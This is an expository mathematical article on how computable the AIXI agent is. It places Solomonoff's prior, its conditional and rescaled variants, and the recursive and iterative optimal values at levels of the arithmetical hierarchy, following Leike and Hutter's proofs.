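# How computable AIXI is, and which goals it can approximately pursue

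## What are AIXI and the arithmetical hierarchy?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). It learns using Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives simpler ones more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because weighing all programs against each other requires answering questions about them that no program can answer.

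A program can still approximate some uncomputable quantities, producing estimates that get closer and closer to the true value, but no program can do this for others. The arithmetical hierarchy, a classification from mathematical logic, sorts problems into levels by how far they are from being computable. Leike and Hutter (2017) found in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that an exactly optimal version of AIXI exists at the third level, and that for any margin ε > 0, a version within ε of the best possible value exists at the second. The second level is the highest that an ordinary computer can approximate, so the result guarantees that a computer can approximate the near-optimal version, but not that it can approximate the exactly optimal one.

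### The agent and its environment

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and its observations are readings from its cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

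The history is the sequence of actions and percepts exchanged so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every finite history, including those that never occur. The environment may respond to any part of the history and may contain traps that the agent can never escape. But the setup assumes that the agent and environment interact only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model, and notes that it fits a program playing chess but not a real robot, whose computer is part of the world.

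Over infinitely many steps the sum of rewards may diverge, so the theory weights them. A discount function assigns a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ to each step, and all the weights together have a finite sum. The weight still to come at step $t$ is the tail sum

$$\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k .$$

The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, all but one percent of the remaining weight falls within the next 459 steps, no matter how old the agent is. With $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$, the same share takes roughly $99t$ steps, so the horizon grows as the agent ages. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) model a finite lifetime by setting the weight to 1 up to step $m$ and to 0 afterwards. In all these cases, the weight $\gamma_k$ on the reward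 at step $k$ doesn't depend on when the agent plans, so the passage of time alone gives it no reason to change its plans.

The value of a policy after a given history is the expected discounted reward from that point on, divided by $\Gamma_t$ so that it lies between 0 and 1. This is the "recursive" value, which counts every reward received. An older "iterative" version counts only the rewards in histories that never end. A policy is optimal in an environment if no other policy has a higher value after any history. An optimal policy exists if there are finitely many actions and percepts, the rewards are bounded and the discount is summable. There may be several optimal policies, since two actions can tie for the best value.

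### Why environments may break off

An environment $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ to each sequence of percepts, given the actions taken. It has to be chronological, which only means that percepts cannot depend on later actions. So far this is ordinary probability. The unusual part is that the theory does not require the probabilities to add up. In a probability measure the continuations of a string sum to exactly the probability of the string. In a semimeasure they may sum to less:

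$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{a} \nu(xa).$$

This happens because some programs stop printing. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal machine (one that can run any program), given coin flips as its program, prints something that begins with $x$. A program $p$ of length $|p|$ that does this contributes $2^{-|p|}$ to $M(x)$. Suppose $p$ prints 10 and then loops forever without printing anything more. It adds $2^{-|p|}$ to $M(10)$ but nothing to $M(100)$ or $M(101)$, so $M(100) + M(101)$ is less than $M(10)$ by at least $2^{-|p|}$. The difference is the semimeasure loss. Leike and Hutter informally interpret it as the probability that the environment ends at that point, though their proofs do not rely on this interpretation.

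Leaving out the programs that stop printing would fix this, but no program can decide which ones print forever. The mixture without them still exists mathematically, but Leike and Hutter show that for some choices of the universal machine, no ordinary program can even converge on its values, so this fix makes the mixture harder to compute. Solomonoff instead rescaled the probabilities of the continuations at every step so that they add up to one. This less drastic fix gives a proper measure, but no program can approximate it purely from below.

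Working only with computable probability measures does not help either, because no program can list them all. Suppose one could. Then a program could also compute a weighted average $M'$ of the whole list, with some positive weight on each measure. We can use $M'$ to construct a bit sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we estimate the probabilities $M'$ gives to 0 and 1 after the bits so far, accurately enough to choose a bit whose probability is sure to be below 2/3. $M'$ therefore gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $(2/3)^t$. But the sequence is computable, so the measure that gives it probability 1 is in the list with some positive weight $w$. $M'$ must then give the first $t$ bits a probability of at least $w$ for every $t$, which is impossible once $(2/3)^t$ is smaller than $w$. Leike and Hutter use a similar diagonal argument to prove that $M$ itself is not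 computable.

Semimeasures avoid the problem if we require only approximation from below. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can print lower bounds that rise towards its true value. A program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures. It goes through every program that prints candidate bounds, and holds back any bound for a longer string until the bounds for the string's beginning are high enough to allow it. The resulting list contains only semimeasures and includes every lower semicomputable one. The theory therefore uses all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures as its environments, despite the gaps in their probabilities.

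### The universal mixture and three agents

AIXI's belief about the world is the universal mixture $\xi$, the weighted sum of all these environments:

$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}).$$

The weight $w(\nu)$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$ on a fixed reference machine. Every environment gets a positive weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The mixture $\xi$ is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class of environments it mixes. Because some of those environments assign the possible next percepts a total probability below 1, $\xi$ does too, so it is not a measure.

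Such a mixture is attractive because it learns well. For pure prediction, with no actions involved, Solomonoff proved that if a computable measure $\mu$ generates the data, the expected squared differences between the predictions of $M$ and those of $\mu$ add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln\sqrt{2}$ over all time. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this total is at most about 347, even over an infinite sequence, so the differences must tend to zero. The guarantee for an agent is weaker. Under $\xi$ it learns to predict the value of the policy it actually follows, but not necessarily what would have happened had it acted differently. The reference machine also matters, since Leike constructs machines whose weights are so lopsided that AIXI never takes an exploratory action.

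AIMU, AINU and AIXI are optimal policies that differ only in their environment. AIMU is optimal in a known computable environment $\mu$ that is a proper measure, so the interaction never ends. AINU is optimal in a given lower semicomputable environment $\nu$, which can be one where the interaction may end. AIXI is optimal in the universal mixture $\xi$. Since $\xi$ is one of the environments $\nu$, any result proved for AINU in every such environment also holds for AIXI. Results about AIMU do not carry over to AIXI, because $\xi$ is not a proper measure. When actions tie for best, each name refers to more than one policy.

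### Sorting questions by their quantifiers

We can number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. A computer can check whether program $n$ halts within $s$ steps by running it for $s$ steps. Program $n$ halts if there exists some $s$ such that it halts within $s$ steps. A computer can confirm this by running the program until it halts, but if the program never halts, the computer will wait forever. The level $\Sigma_1$ consists of questions of this form, with one "there exists" quantifier in front of a condition that a computer can always check.

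"Program $n$ never halts" is the negation. It begins with "for all $s$", so it belongs to $\Pi_1$. Running the program can refute it but never confirm it. No program can decide, for every $n$, whether program $n$ halts, because someone could then write a program that applies this decider to its own code and does the opposite of the result.

The statement "program $n$ halts on every input" means that for all inputs $x$ there is an $s$ such that $n$ halts on $x$ within $s$ steps. It has two quantifiers and belongs to $\Pi_2$. Finite observation can neither confirm nor refute it, because infinitely many inputs always remain untested and a run that has not stopped yet may still stop later. The negation, "there is an input on which $n$ runs forever", belongs to $\Sigma_2$. So does "program $n$ halts on only finitely many inputs", which means that there is a bound $m$ such that for all $x > m$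 and all $s$, program $n$ has not halted on $x$ after $s$ steps. The two consecutive "for all" quantifiers count as one, since a single search can run through all pairs $(x, s)$.

In general a set $A$ of natural numbers is in $\Sigma_n$ if there is a checkable relation $\eta$ such that

$$k \in A \iff \exists k_1\, \forall k_2\, \exists k_3 \dots\; \eta(k, k_1, \dots, k_n)$$

with $n$ alternating quantifiers, the first of them "there exists". A set is in $\Pi_n$ if its complement is in $\Sigma_n$, which amounts to starting with "for all". The overlap of $\Sigma_n$ and $\Pi_n$ is $\Delta_n$. (Most papers write $\Sigma^0_n$, $\Pi^0_n$ and $\Delta^0_n$; the superscript plays no role here.) At the bottom, $\Delta_1$ consists of the decidable sets. If a computer can confirm both membership and non-membership, it can run the two searches side by side, and one of them must succeed. Everything in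 $\Sigma_n$ or $\Pi_n$ also lies in $\Delta_{n+1}$, since one can always add a quantifier that does nothing. The levels never collapse, and each contains sets that the levels below it lack.

If we number every pair of a history and an action, we can treat a policy as the set of pairs in which the action is the one the policy picks after that history. Leike and Hutter point out that a policy in $\Sigma_n$ or $\Pi_n$ is also in $\Delta_n$. There are only finitely many actions, so the policy does not pick a given action exactly when it picks one of the others.

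### Oracles and hardness

Another way to describe the levels is in terms of machines. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines, in one step, whether any given ordinary program halts. A computer with a halting oracle can do much more than an ordinary one. For example, it can search for a counterexample to "program $n$ halts on every input" by asking the oracle about each input in turn. It will find a counterexample if one exists, and otherwise it will search forever, just as an ordinary computer waits forever for a program that never halts.

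Machines with a halting oracle have their own halting problem, which that oracle cannot solve. A stronger oracle that solves it leads to the next level of the hierarchy, and so on. By Post's theorem, a set is in $\Sigma_n$ exactly when a machine with an oracle for a hardest $\Sigma_{n-1}$ problem can confirm membership in it. The sets in $\Delta_2$ are therefore exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle can decide.

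The word "hardest" has an exact meaning. A set $A$ is hard for a level if every set $B$ in that level reduces to it, in the sense that some computable function $f$ satisfies

$$k \in B \iff f(k) \in A .$$

An algorithm that decides $A$ could then be used to decide every set in the level. A set that is hard for a level and also belongs to it is complete for that level. Halting is complete for $\Sigma_1$. For any statement "there is an $m$ with $\eta(k,m)$", we can write a program that tries $m = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and halts when it finds one that works. This program halts exactly if the statement is true. Similarly, "halts on every input" is complete for $\Pi_2$. For any statement "for all $a$ there is a $b$ with $\eta(k,a,b)$", we can write a program that takes $a$ as input and halts when it finds a suitable $b$. This program halts on every input exactly if the statement is true.

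Membership in a class thus gives an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, and hardness gives a lower bound. If a policy is in $\Delta_3$, it is no harder than that class, but it might be much easier. If it is also $\Pi_2$-hard, it is at least as hard as every problem in $\Pi_2$. The hardness proofs for AIXI and related agents all resemble the reductions above, in that they build an environment where the best action depends on the answer to a hard question.

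### Levels for real-valued functions

Probabilities and values are real numbers, which a machine generally cannot print in full, so the levels need a version for functions that map a finite string $x$ (such as a history) to a real number $f(x)$. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) defines the main classes by what a program can output when given $x$ and a counter $k$. The paper calls the first class below "estimable" because "computable" has several meanings, but the table uses "computable" because it is more common.

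| Name | Level | What the program supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | $\Delta_1$ | a number within $1/k$ of $f(x)$ |
| Lower semicomputable | $\Sigma_1$ | numbers that rise to $f(x)$ as $k$ grows |
| Upper semicomputable | $\Pi_1$ | numbers that fall to $f(x)$ as $k$ grows |
| Limit computable | $\Delta_2$ | numbers that converge to $f(x)$ as $k$ grows, at no known rate |

*Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025) gives an example of a number that is approximable from below: the sum $c$ of $2^{-e}$ over all $e$ such that program $e$ halts. If we run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding $2^{-e}$ whenever program $e$ halts, the running total climbs to $c$. If $c$ were computable, we could wait until the total came within $2^{-n}$ of it. After that, no program with a number up to $n$ could newly halt, because it would push the total past $c$, so we would know which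 of those programs halt. Since the halting problem is undecidable, $c$ is not computable, and we cannot compute how far the running total is from $c$.

This obstacle disappears when the total is known in advance, which is why AIMU is much closer to being computable than AIXI. If a lower semicomputable environment is a proper measure, then for fixed actions the probabilities of all percept sequences of length $t$ sum to 1. We can compute lower bounds for all of them at once and wait until the bounds add up to more than $1 - 1/k$. Each bound is then within $1/k$ of the true probability. So every lower semicomputable measure is computable, and an environment in this theory can be uncomputable only if it has gaps, where its probabilities sum to less than 1.

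Limit computability becomes relevant once an agent updates its beliefs, because prediction requires the conditional probability of a continuation, $M(xy \mid x) = M(xy)/M(x)$. The numerator and denominator can both be approximated from below, but as their lower bounds rise, the ratio can move up or down. Its estimates therefore converge, but not from a known side. Leike and Hutter show that this conditional probability is limit computable but neither lower nor upper semicomputable. The ratios of $\xi$-probabilities that an AIXI-like agent uses are also limit computable.

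Leike and Hutter describe the program behind a limit-computable function as an anytime algorithm. It gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped, and that answer is close to correct if the program has run long enough. Nobody knows how long that is, and a computable rule for finding out would make the function itself computable.

The questions in $\Delta_2$ are exactly those for which an ordinary machine can print a sequence of guesses, 0 or 1, that eventually settles on the right answer. Given such a sequence, the answer is yes exactly if all guesses are 1 after some point, which is a $\Sigma_2$ statement. The answer is also yes exactly if for every point there is a later guess of 1, which is a $\Pi_2$ statement, so the question lies in $\Delta_2$. In the other direction, a machine with a halting oracle can decide any question in $\Delta_2$, and an ordinary machine can imitate that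 machine by assuming, in round $k$, that a program halts only if it does so within $k$ steps. The original computation consults the oracle finitely many times, so from some round on, all of the assumed replies are correct and the output no longer changes. No ordinary machine can do this for questions outside $\Delta_2$, such as whether a program halts on every input. For questions in $\Delta_3$, an anytime algorithm still exists, but it needs a halting oracle.

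All of this concerns finite inputs. According to a discussion under the forum post *the arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, which announces an introduction to the subject written with Hutter, Solomonoff's conditional probabilities have a discrete input and a real output, and the theory of such functions is sometimes simpler. A goal defined on infinite histories has an infinite input, so it must also be continuous to be computable.

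### Which definition of $\Delta_n$

Leike and Hutter give a real-valued function $f$ the level of the set of all pairs $(x, q)$ with $q$ rational and $f(x) > q$, whereas the table defines the levels by approximation. In a footnote, they add that their results also hold for a slightly different definition, and they cite Manlio Valenti's 2016 master's thesis.

The choice makes no difference for $\Sigma_n$, because confirming $f(x) > q$ for ever larger $q$ is the same as approximating $f(x)$ from below. It does matter for $\Delta_n$, because deciding the set of pairs requires determining whether $f(x) > q$ even when $q$ equals $f(x)$, and no approximation, however good, can settle that case.

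An example shows the two coming apart. Take a $\Sigma_2$ statement about $x$, "there is an $i$ such that for all $j$, $R(x,i,j)$", where $R$ is checkable. Let

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2^{-i} & \text{if } i \text{ is the least witness of the statement,}\\ 0 & \text{if there is no witness.}\end{cases}$$

A machine with a halting oracle can compute $f(x)$ to within $2^{-k}$. For each $i = 0, 1, \dots, k$, it uses the oracle to check whether $R(x,i,j)$ holds for all $j$, which is a $\Pi_1$ question. It prints $2^{-i}$ for the least $i$ that passes, or 0 if none does, in which case the error is at most $2^{-k-1}$. But $f(x) > 0$ exactly when the $\Sigma_2$ statement is true. If that statement is $\Sigma_2$-complete, the set of pairs $(x,q)$ with $f(x) > q$ is not in $\Delta_2$, because deciding the pairs with $q = 0$ would decide every $\Sigma_2$ question. So $f$ is in $\Delta_2$ if we define this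 by approximation, but not if we define it by the set of pairs.

The function $1 - f$ satisfies the definition by pairs, although $f$ does not. To decide whether $1 - f(x) > q$ when $q < 1$, the oracle machine only has to check that none of the finitely many $i$ with $2^{-i} \ge 1 - q$ is a witness. When $q \ge 1$, the answer is always no. Taken literally, the definition by pairs therefore conflicts with a lemma that Leike and Hutter rely on throughout, which says that sums, differences and products of $\Delta_n$ functions are also $\Delta_n$. Their proof uses convergent approximations, and the lemma is true under the definition by approximation. The slip looks harmless for their results, but it is a good reason to prefer the definition by approximation.

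From here on, a real-valued function is in $\Delta_n$ if a machine with the oracle one level down can approximate it to any preset precision. The machine has no oracle for $\Delta_1$, a halting oracle for $\Delta_2$, and an oracle for a $\Sigma_2$-complete problem for $\Delta_3$. The case $n = 2$ matches the table. If a program's estimates converge to $f(x)$, a halting oracle can tell whether they will ever again move by more than $2^{-k}$ after a given step, so the machine can check successive steps until it finds one after which they will not. Conversely, an ordinary program can simulate the oracle machine using assumed oracle replies, as described above, and produce convergent estimates. The definition also agrees with the usual hierarchy for single real numbers, due to Zheng and Weihrauch. *On the Arithmetic Complexity of the Bandwidth of Bandlimited Signals* (2022) notes that in this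 hierarchy a number is computable exactly if it is in both $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$, that is, approximable from below and from above.

Comparing values exactly can be harder than approximating them. Let $f$ and $g$ be functions in $\Delta_n$. The statement $f(x) > g(x)$ is in $\Sigma_n$, because if it is true, a good enough approximation will eventually show it. The statement $f(x) = g(x)$ is only in $\Pi_n$, because however closely the two approximations agree, a closer approximation may still show a difference.

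## How hard is it to compute the value of AIXI's best course of action?

AIXI ranks actions by expected reward, so we start with the probabilities used to compute it. Solomonoff's prior $M$ is the simplest case because it predicts a sequence and involves no actions.

### Four versions of Solomonoff's prior

$M$ is lower semicomputable because we can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to the running total for $x$ whenever a program $p$ has printed $x$. The conditional probability $M(xy \mid x)$ is only limit computable, because it is a ratio of two numbers whose estimates both rise. Suppose the lower bounds are 0.1 for $M(xy)$ and 0.2 for $M(x)$, which gives a ratio of 0.5. If the bound for $M(x)$ rises to 0.4, the ratio drops to 0.25. If the bound for $M(xy)$ then rises to 0.3, the ratio increases to 0.75. The ratio does converge, since $M(x)$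 is never zero. However, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that more computation never makes an approximation from below worse, which isn't guaranteed for an estimate that merely converges.

Could a cleverer program approximate the conditional probability from below after all? Sterkenburg has a short proof that it could not. Suppose such a program exists, and take binary strings. We let it work in parallel on the probability of a 1 after the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, until one of its lower bounds exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because the sequence 111... is computable and the predictions of $M$ converge to the truth on every computable sequence. Say it happens after $t_0$ ones. We write down those $t_0$ ones, followed by a 0. Then we do the same with the strings that continue $1^{t_0}0$ with more ones, and write another 0 once a lower bound exceeds 1/2. Repeating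 this forever gives the sequence

$$1^{t_0}\,0\,1^{t_1}\,0\,1^{t_2}\,0 \dots$$

A program produced the sequence, so it is computable, and the predictions of $M$ should converge on it. But at each of its infinitely many zeros, $M$ assigned a probability of more than one half to a 1, which contradicts this convergence.

The proof uses the lower bounds only to confirm that a probability exceeds 1/2. Estimates that only converge cannot confirm this, since an estimate above 1/2 may drop again, so the proof does not rule out limit computability. The conditional probability cannot be approximated from above either, for a simpler reason. Given the empty string, the conditional probability of $x$ is $M(x)$, which a program can approximate from below. If a program could also approximate it from above, $M$ would be computable, which it is not.

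Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, first proved the result by a longer route. They started from a sequence in which every second bit copies the bit before it, but the probability that $M$ gives to the copies does not converge to 1. Their 2017 paper uses Sterkenburg's proof instead. The technique of building a sequence against the predictor is older than both proofs. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, discusses how Hilary Putnam used a diagonal proof against the "universal learning machine" that he took to be the aim of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg notes that such arguments can be repeated with oracles, so no level of the hierarchy contains a predictor that is universal for all the predictors of that level.

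Solomonoff's rescaled version, $M_{\text{norm}}$, is a product of one such ratio per symbol, so it is also limit computable. It is neither lower nor upper semicomputable, because a proper measure that is either one is computable, and the usual diagonal argument shows that $M_{\text{norm}}$ is not. Rescaling never lowers a probability, so $M_{\text{norm}}$ keeps the learning guarantee of $M$.

The version that leaves out every program with finite output is worse. We can write it as

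$$\overline{M}(x) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \sum_{|y| = n} M(xy).$$

The sum is the probability that a program prints $x$ and then at least $n$ more symbols. A program that stops after 50 symbols no longer counts once $xy$ is longer than 50 symbols. The sums never increase as $n$ grows, but an algorithm can only approximate each of them from below. A machine with a halting oracle can compute each sum to any precision, so it can print upper bounds that converge to $\overline{M}(x)$. A real-valued function is in $\Pi_2$ when a machine with a halting oracle can approximate it from above in this way.

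Without the oracle, even convergent estimates can be out of reach. Leike and Hutter prove this by building a special universal machine, and their construction is easiest to follow with the question of whether program $n$ halts on every input. Let $p_n$ be a program that prints $n+1$ ones and a 0, then runs program $n$ on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, printing another 0 each time a run halts. Its output is infinite exactly if program $n$ halts on every input. The special machine runs $p_n$ when its input is $1^{n+1}0$. If the input begins with 00, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest, and if the input begins with 01, it does the same but swaps zeros and ones in the output. Because of the swap, these last two kinds of input contribute equally to the string $1^{n+1}0$ and to its mirror image $0^{n+1}1$. Only $p_n$ makes a difference:

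$$\overline{M}(1^{n+1}0) - \overline{M}(0^{n+1}1) = \begin{cases} 2^{-n-2} & \text{if program } n \text{ halts on every input,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $\overline{M}$ were limit computable, estimates of this difference would eventually stay above or below $2^{-n-3}$. An ordinary program could then settle on the right answer for every $n$, which is impossible because the question is $\Pi_2$-complete. Leike and Hutter leave open whether $\overline{M}$ is limit computable for some other universal machine.

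The table below lists their results for all four versions. In the last two rows, the statements about where a prior does not belong hold for specially chosen machines.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $\Sigma_1$, not $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$, not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
| $M_{\text{norm}}$ ($M$ rescaled) | $\Delta_2$, not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ | $\Delta_2$, not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
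| $\overline{M}$ (infinite output only) | $\Pi_2$, not $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_3$, not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$ |
| $\overline{M}_{\text{norm}}$ ($\overline{M}$ rescaled) | $\Delta_3$, not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$ | $\Delta_3$, not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$ |

Rescaling $\overline{M}$ only means dividing it by the constant $\overline{M}(\text{empty string})$. This still raises the level, because a machine with a halting oracle can approximate both numbers from above, but as the approximations decrease, their ratio can again rise or fall.

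### The value that counts every reward

The recursive value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$, is

$$V^{\text{rec}}(\pi, h) = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e_{t:k}} r_k\, \nu^\pi(e_{t:k} \mid h),$$

where $\nu^\pi(e_{t:k} \mid h)$ is the probability that the percepts $e_{t:k}$ come next after $h$ if $\pi$ picks the actions. The inner sum runs over all percept sequences from step $t$ to step $k$. The formula weights the reward at step $k$ by the probability that the history gets that far, and whatever happens later makes no difference to it. The name comes from the fact that this value satisfies a recursion: the value now is the expected discounted reward of the next step plus the suitably weighted value of what follows.

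(In *On the Computability of AIXI*, $W$ stands for this value and $V$ for the iterative one, while the 2017 paper has them the other way round. The superscripts here avoid the problem.)

The optimal value is the highest value that any policy achieves. To see where it lies in the hierarchy, it helps to cut the future off at some step $m$ and to postpone all division. Let $N_m(h)$ be the most discounted reward a policy can collect from step $t$ to step $m$, where each reward is weighted by the full probability $\nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k})$ rather than the conditional one. If $h$ already has length $m$, there is nothing left to collect and $N_m(h) = 0$. Otherwise

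$$N_m(h) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \Big( \gamma_t r_t\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) + N_m(h a_t e_t) \Big).$$

The agent picks the best action, the environment responds with one of its possible percepts, and this alternates until step $m$. Dividing by what we left out gives the optimal recursive value:

$$V^{\text{rec}}_*(h) = \frac{\lim_{m\to\infty} N_m(h)}{\Gamma_t\; \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

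(Leike and Hutter write all the maxima and sums in front of the rewards. Read literally, that would count an early reward once for every way in which the history could continue, so the nested form is safer.)

Leike and Hutter show that this value is limit computable for every lower semicomputable environment and every lower semicomputable discount function. For a fixed $m$, the numerator $N_m(h)$ contains finitely many probabilities and discount weights, and a program can approximate each of them from below. The rewards come from a finite list of nonnegative numbers, which we can take to be computable. Adding, multiplying, or taking the maximum of rising nonnegative lower bounds gives another rising lower bound, so $N_m(h)$ is lower semicomputable.

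Now let $m$ grow. The proof needs rewards to be nonnegative here, because a negative reward at step $m+1$ could lower the total. With nonnegative rewards, a policy keeps whatever it has collected by step $m$, so $N_m(h)$ never falls as $m$ grows. Our lower bound for $N_m(h)$ rises with computing time, so a program can increase $m$ and the computing time together, and its output rises to the limit. This limit equals the best total over an infinite future, which is the supremum of the totals that policies reach by finite steps, because we can maximise over policies and steps in either order.

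The denominator is simpler, because a program can approximate both $\Gamma_t$, which is a sum of weights, and the probability of the history from below. The numerator and denominator thus both converge from below, and their quotient converges as long as the denominator is positive. Under the universal mixture $\xi$, the denominator is always positive if $\Gamma_t$ never reaches zero, because every finite history has positive probability. For other environments, the denominator may be zero. Its lower bounds then stay at zero forever, and the program can keep printing 0 as a conventional value.

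The optimal recursive value is in $\Delta_2$, the same level as the conditional probabilities of $M$, and for much the same reason. The total before division is lower semicomputable, like $M$ itself, but dividing by the probability of what has already happened spoils approximation from below. Choosing the best actions over an infinite future does not raise the level, but it greatly increases the running time. With two actions and four percepts, looking ten steps ahead requires going through $8^{10}$ histories, about a billion, and we can't tell from the level how many steps are enough.

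### The value that counts only endless histories

Hutter's 2005 book defined AIXI's value differently. Leike and Hutter call the older definition the natural adaptation of minimax search, the standard way to plan in a two-player game, to an environment that behaves randomly. One looks $m$ steps ahead, adds up the rewards along each possible history, weights each total by the probability of that whole history, and then lets $m$ grow:

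$$V^{\text{it}}(\pi, h) = \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{k=t}^{m} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e_{t:m}} r_k\, \nu^\pi(e_{t:m} \mid h) .$$

The only change is that the reward at step $k$ is now weighted by the probability of histories that last until step $m$, instead of those that last until step $k$. If $\nu$ is a proper measure, the two probabilities are equal, because the continuations of a history have the same total probability as the history itself. If $\nu$ has gaps, some histories with a reward at step $k$ end before step $m$, so their rewards are left out, and in the limit only histories that never end contribute to the value.

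Leike and Hutter describe an example with two actions. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action $\beta$ gives a small reward $\varepsilon$, and the environment continues forever but gives no further reward. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the discount weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, so that the first reward has a weight of 1/2 and all the weights sum to 1.

| Action | Looking 1 step ahead | Looking 2 or more steps ahead | Iterative value | Recursive value |
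|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\beta$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The iterative agent takes $\beta$ and collects a hundredth of the reward it could have had. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the iterative agent can give up a share of the expected reward arbitrarily close to all of it. The table also shows why the proof for the recursive value fails here. The best value falls from 0.5 in the first column to 0.005 in the second, so looking further ahead has lowered it. In general, the finite-horizon values rise when new rewards come in and fall when histories end, and we cannot tell which will happen next.

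The iterative value treats a history that ends as if it had earned nothing. Leike and Hutter describe it as conditioning on surviving forever, which is slightly misleading because the formula never divides by the probability of survival. Suppose the environment has a 10% chance of ending at every step, whatever the agent does. The probability of lasting until step $m$ is $0.9^m$, which tends to zero, so every policy has an iterative value of zero. An iterative agent in this environment has no reason to prefer a reward of 1 at every step to no reward at all. With the same discount as before, the recursive value is about 0.82 for the first and 0 for the second.

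Leike and Hutter decline to take a side in the separate dispute over whether an environment's missing probability should count as an ending. Sterkenburg sees a tension in this reading, because defenders of the framework call it universal on the grounds that we can encode anything into the sequence to be predicted, and that should include the ending. Suppose we add a percept that means "it is over", give it the missing probability, and have it repeat forever with reward 0. The new environment has no missing probability, so the two definitions of value agree there, and both give the recursive value of the old environment. The recursive value is therefore ordinary expected reward, on the assumption that a history earns nothing after it ends. The new percept does not make the environment easier to compute, though. Its probability is the gap between the probability of a string and the total probability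 of its continuations, and no program can in general confirm that another program will never print again.

### Why the iterative value is in $\Pi_2$

To place the optimal iterative value in the hierarchy, let $f(m)$ be its numerator at horizon $m$, again before any division:

$$f(m) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) \sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k .$$

For each $m$, $f(m)$ is lower semicomputable, as before, but it can go up and down as $m$ grows. To remove the upward movements, let $g(m)$ be the same quantity, except that we credit every history that reaches step $m$ in advance with a reward of 1 at every later step, which adds $\Gamma_{m+1}$ to its total. Going from $m$ to $m+1$ replaces one credited reward with the actual one, which is at most 1, and removes the histories that have just ended. Neither change can raise the result, so $g(m)$ never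 rises. Since $g(m)$ exceeds $f(m)$ by at most $\Gamma_{m+1}$, which tends to zero, $f$ and $g$ have the same limit.

Each $g(m)$ is built from finitely many lower semicomputable numbers, so a machine with a halting oracle can compute it to any precision. The machine can do the same for the denominator. If the denominator is positive, the machine can compute decreasing upper bounds that converge to the optimal iterative value, which is therefore in $\Pi_2$.

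Leike and Hutter reach the same bound by counting quantifiers. They take the limit of $f$ to be below a number $q$ if there is some $m_0$ such that $f(m) < q$ for all $m \ge m_0$. The condition $f(m) < q$ adds another "for all", since none of the lower bounds on $f(m)$ may reach $q$. The statement is therefore in $\Sigma_2$, which corresponds to approximation from above with a halting oracle. Their argument needs a small repair, because $f(m)$ can stay below $q$ forever and still converge to $q$. Requiring $f(m)$ to stay below $q$ by some fixed rational margin fixes this and keeps the statement in $\Sigma_2$. Their proof that $\overline{M}$ is in $\Pi_2$ needs a similar margin.

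The two proofs are similar because, as Leike and Hutter note, the iterative value relates to the recursive value as $\overline{M}$ relates to $M$. The relation is exact in a simple case. Suppose $M$ generates the observations regardless of what the agent does, and the only reward is a 1 given at step $n$ if the first $n$ symbols are a particular string $x$. Before any division, the recursive value is $\gamma_n M(x)$. The iterative value is $\gamma_n \overline{M}(x)$, because it excludes the reward whenever the program generating the observations later stops printing.

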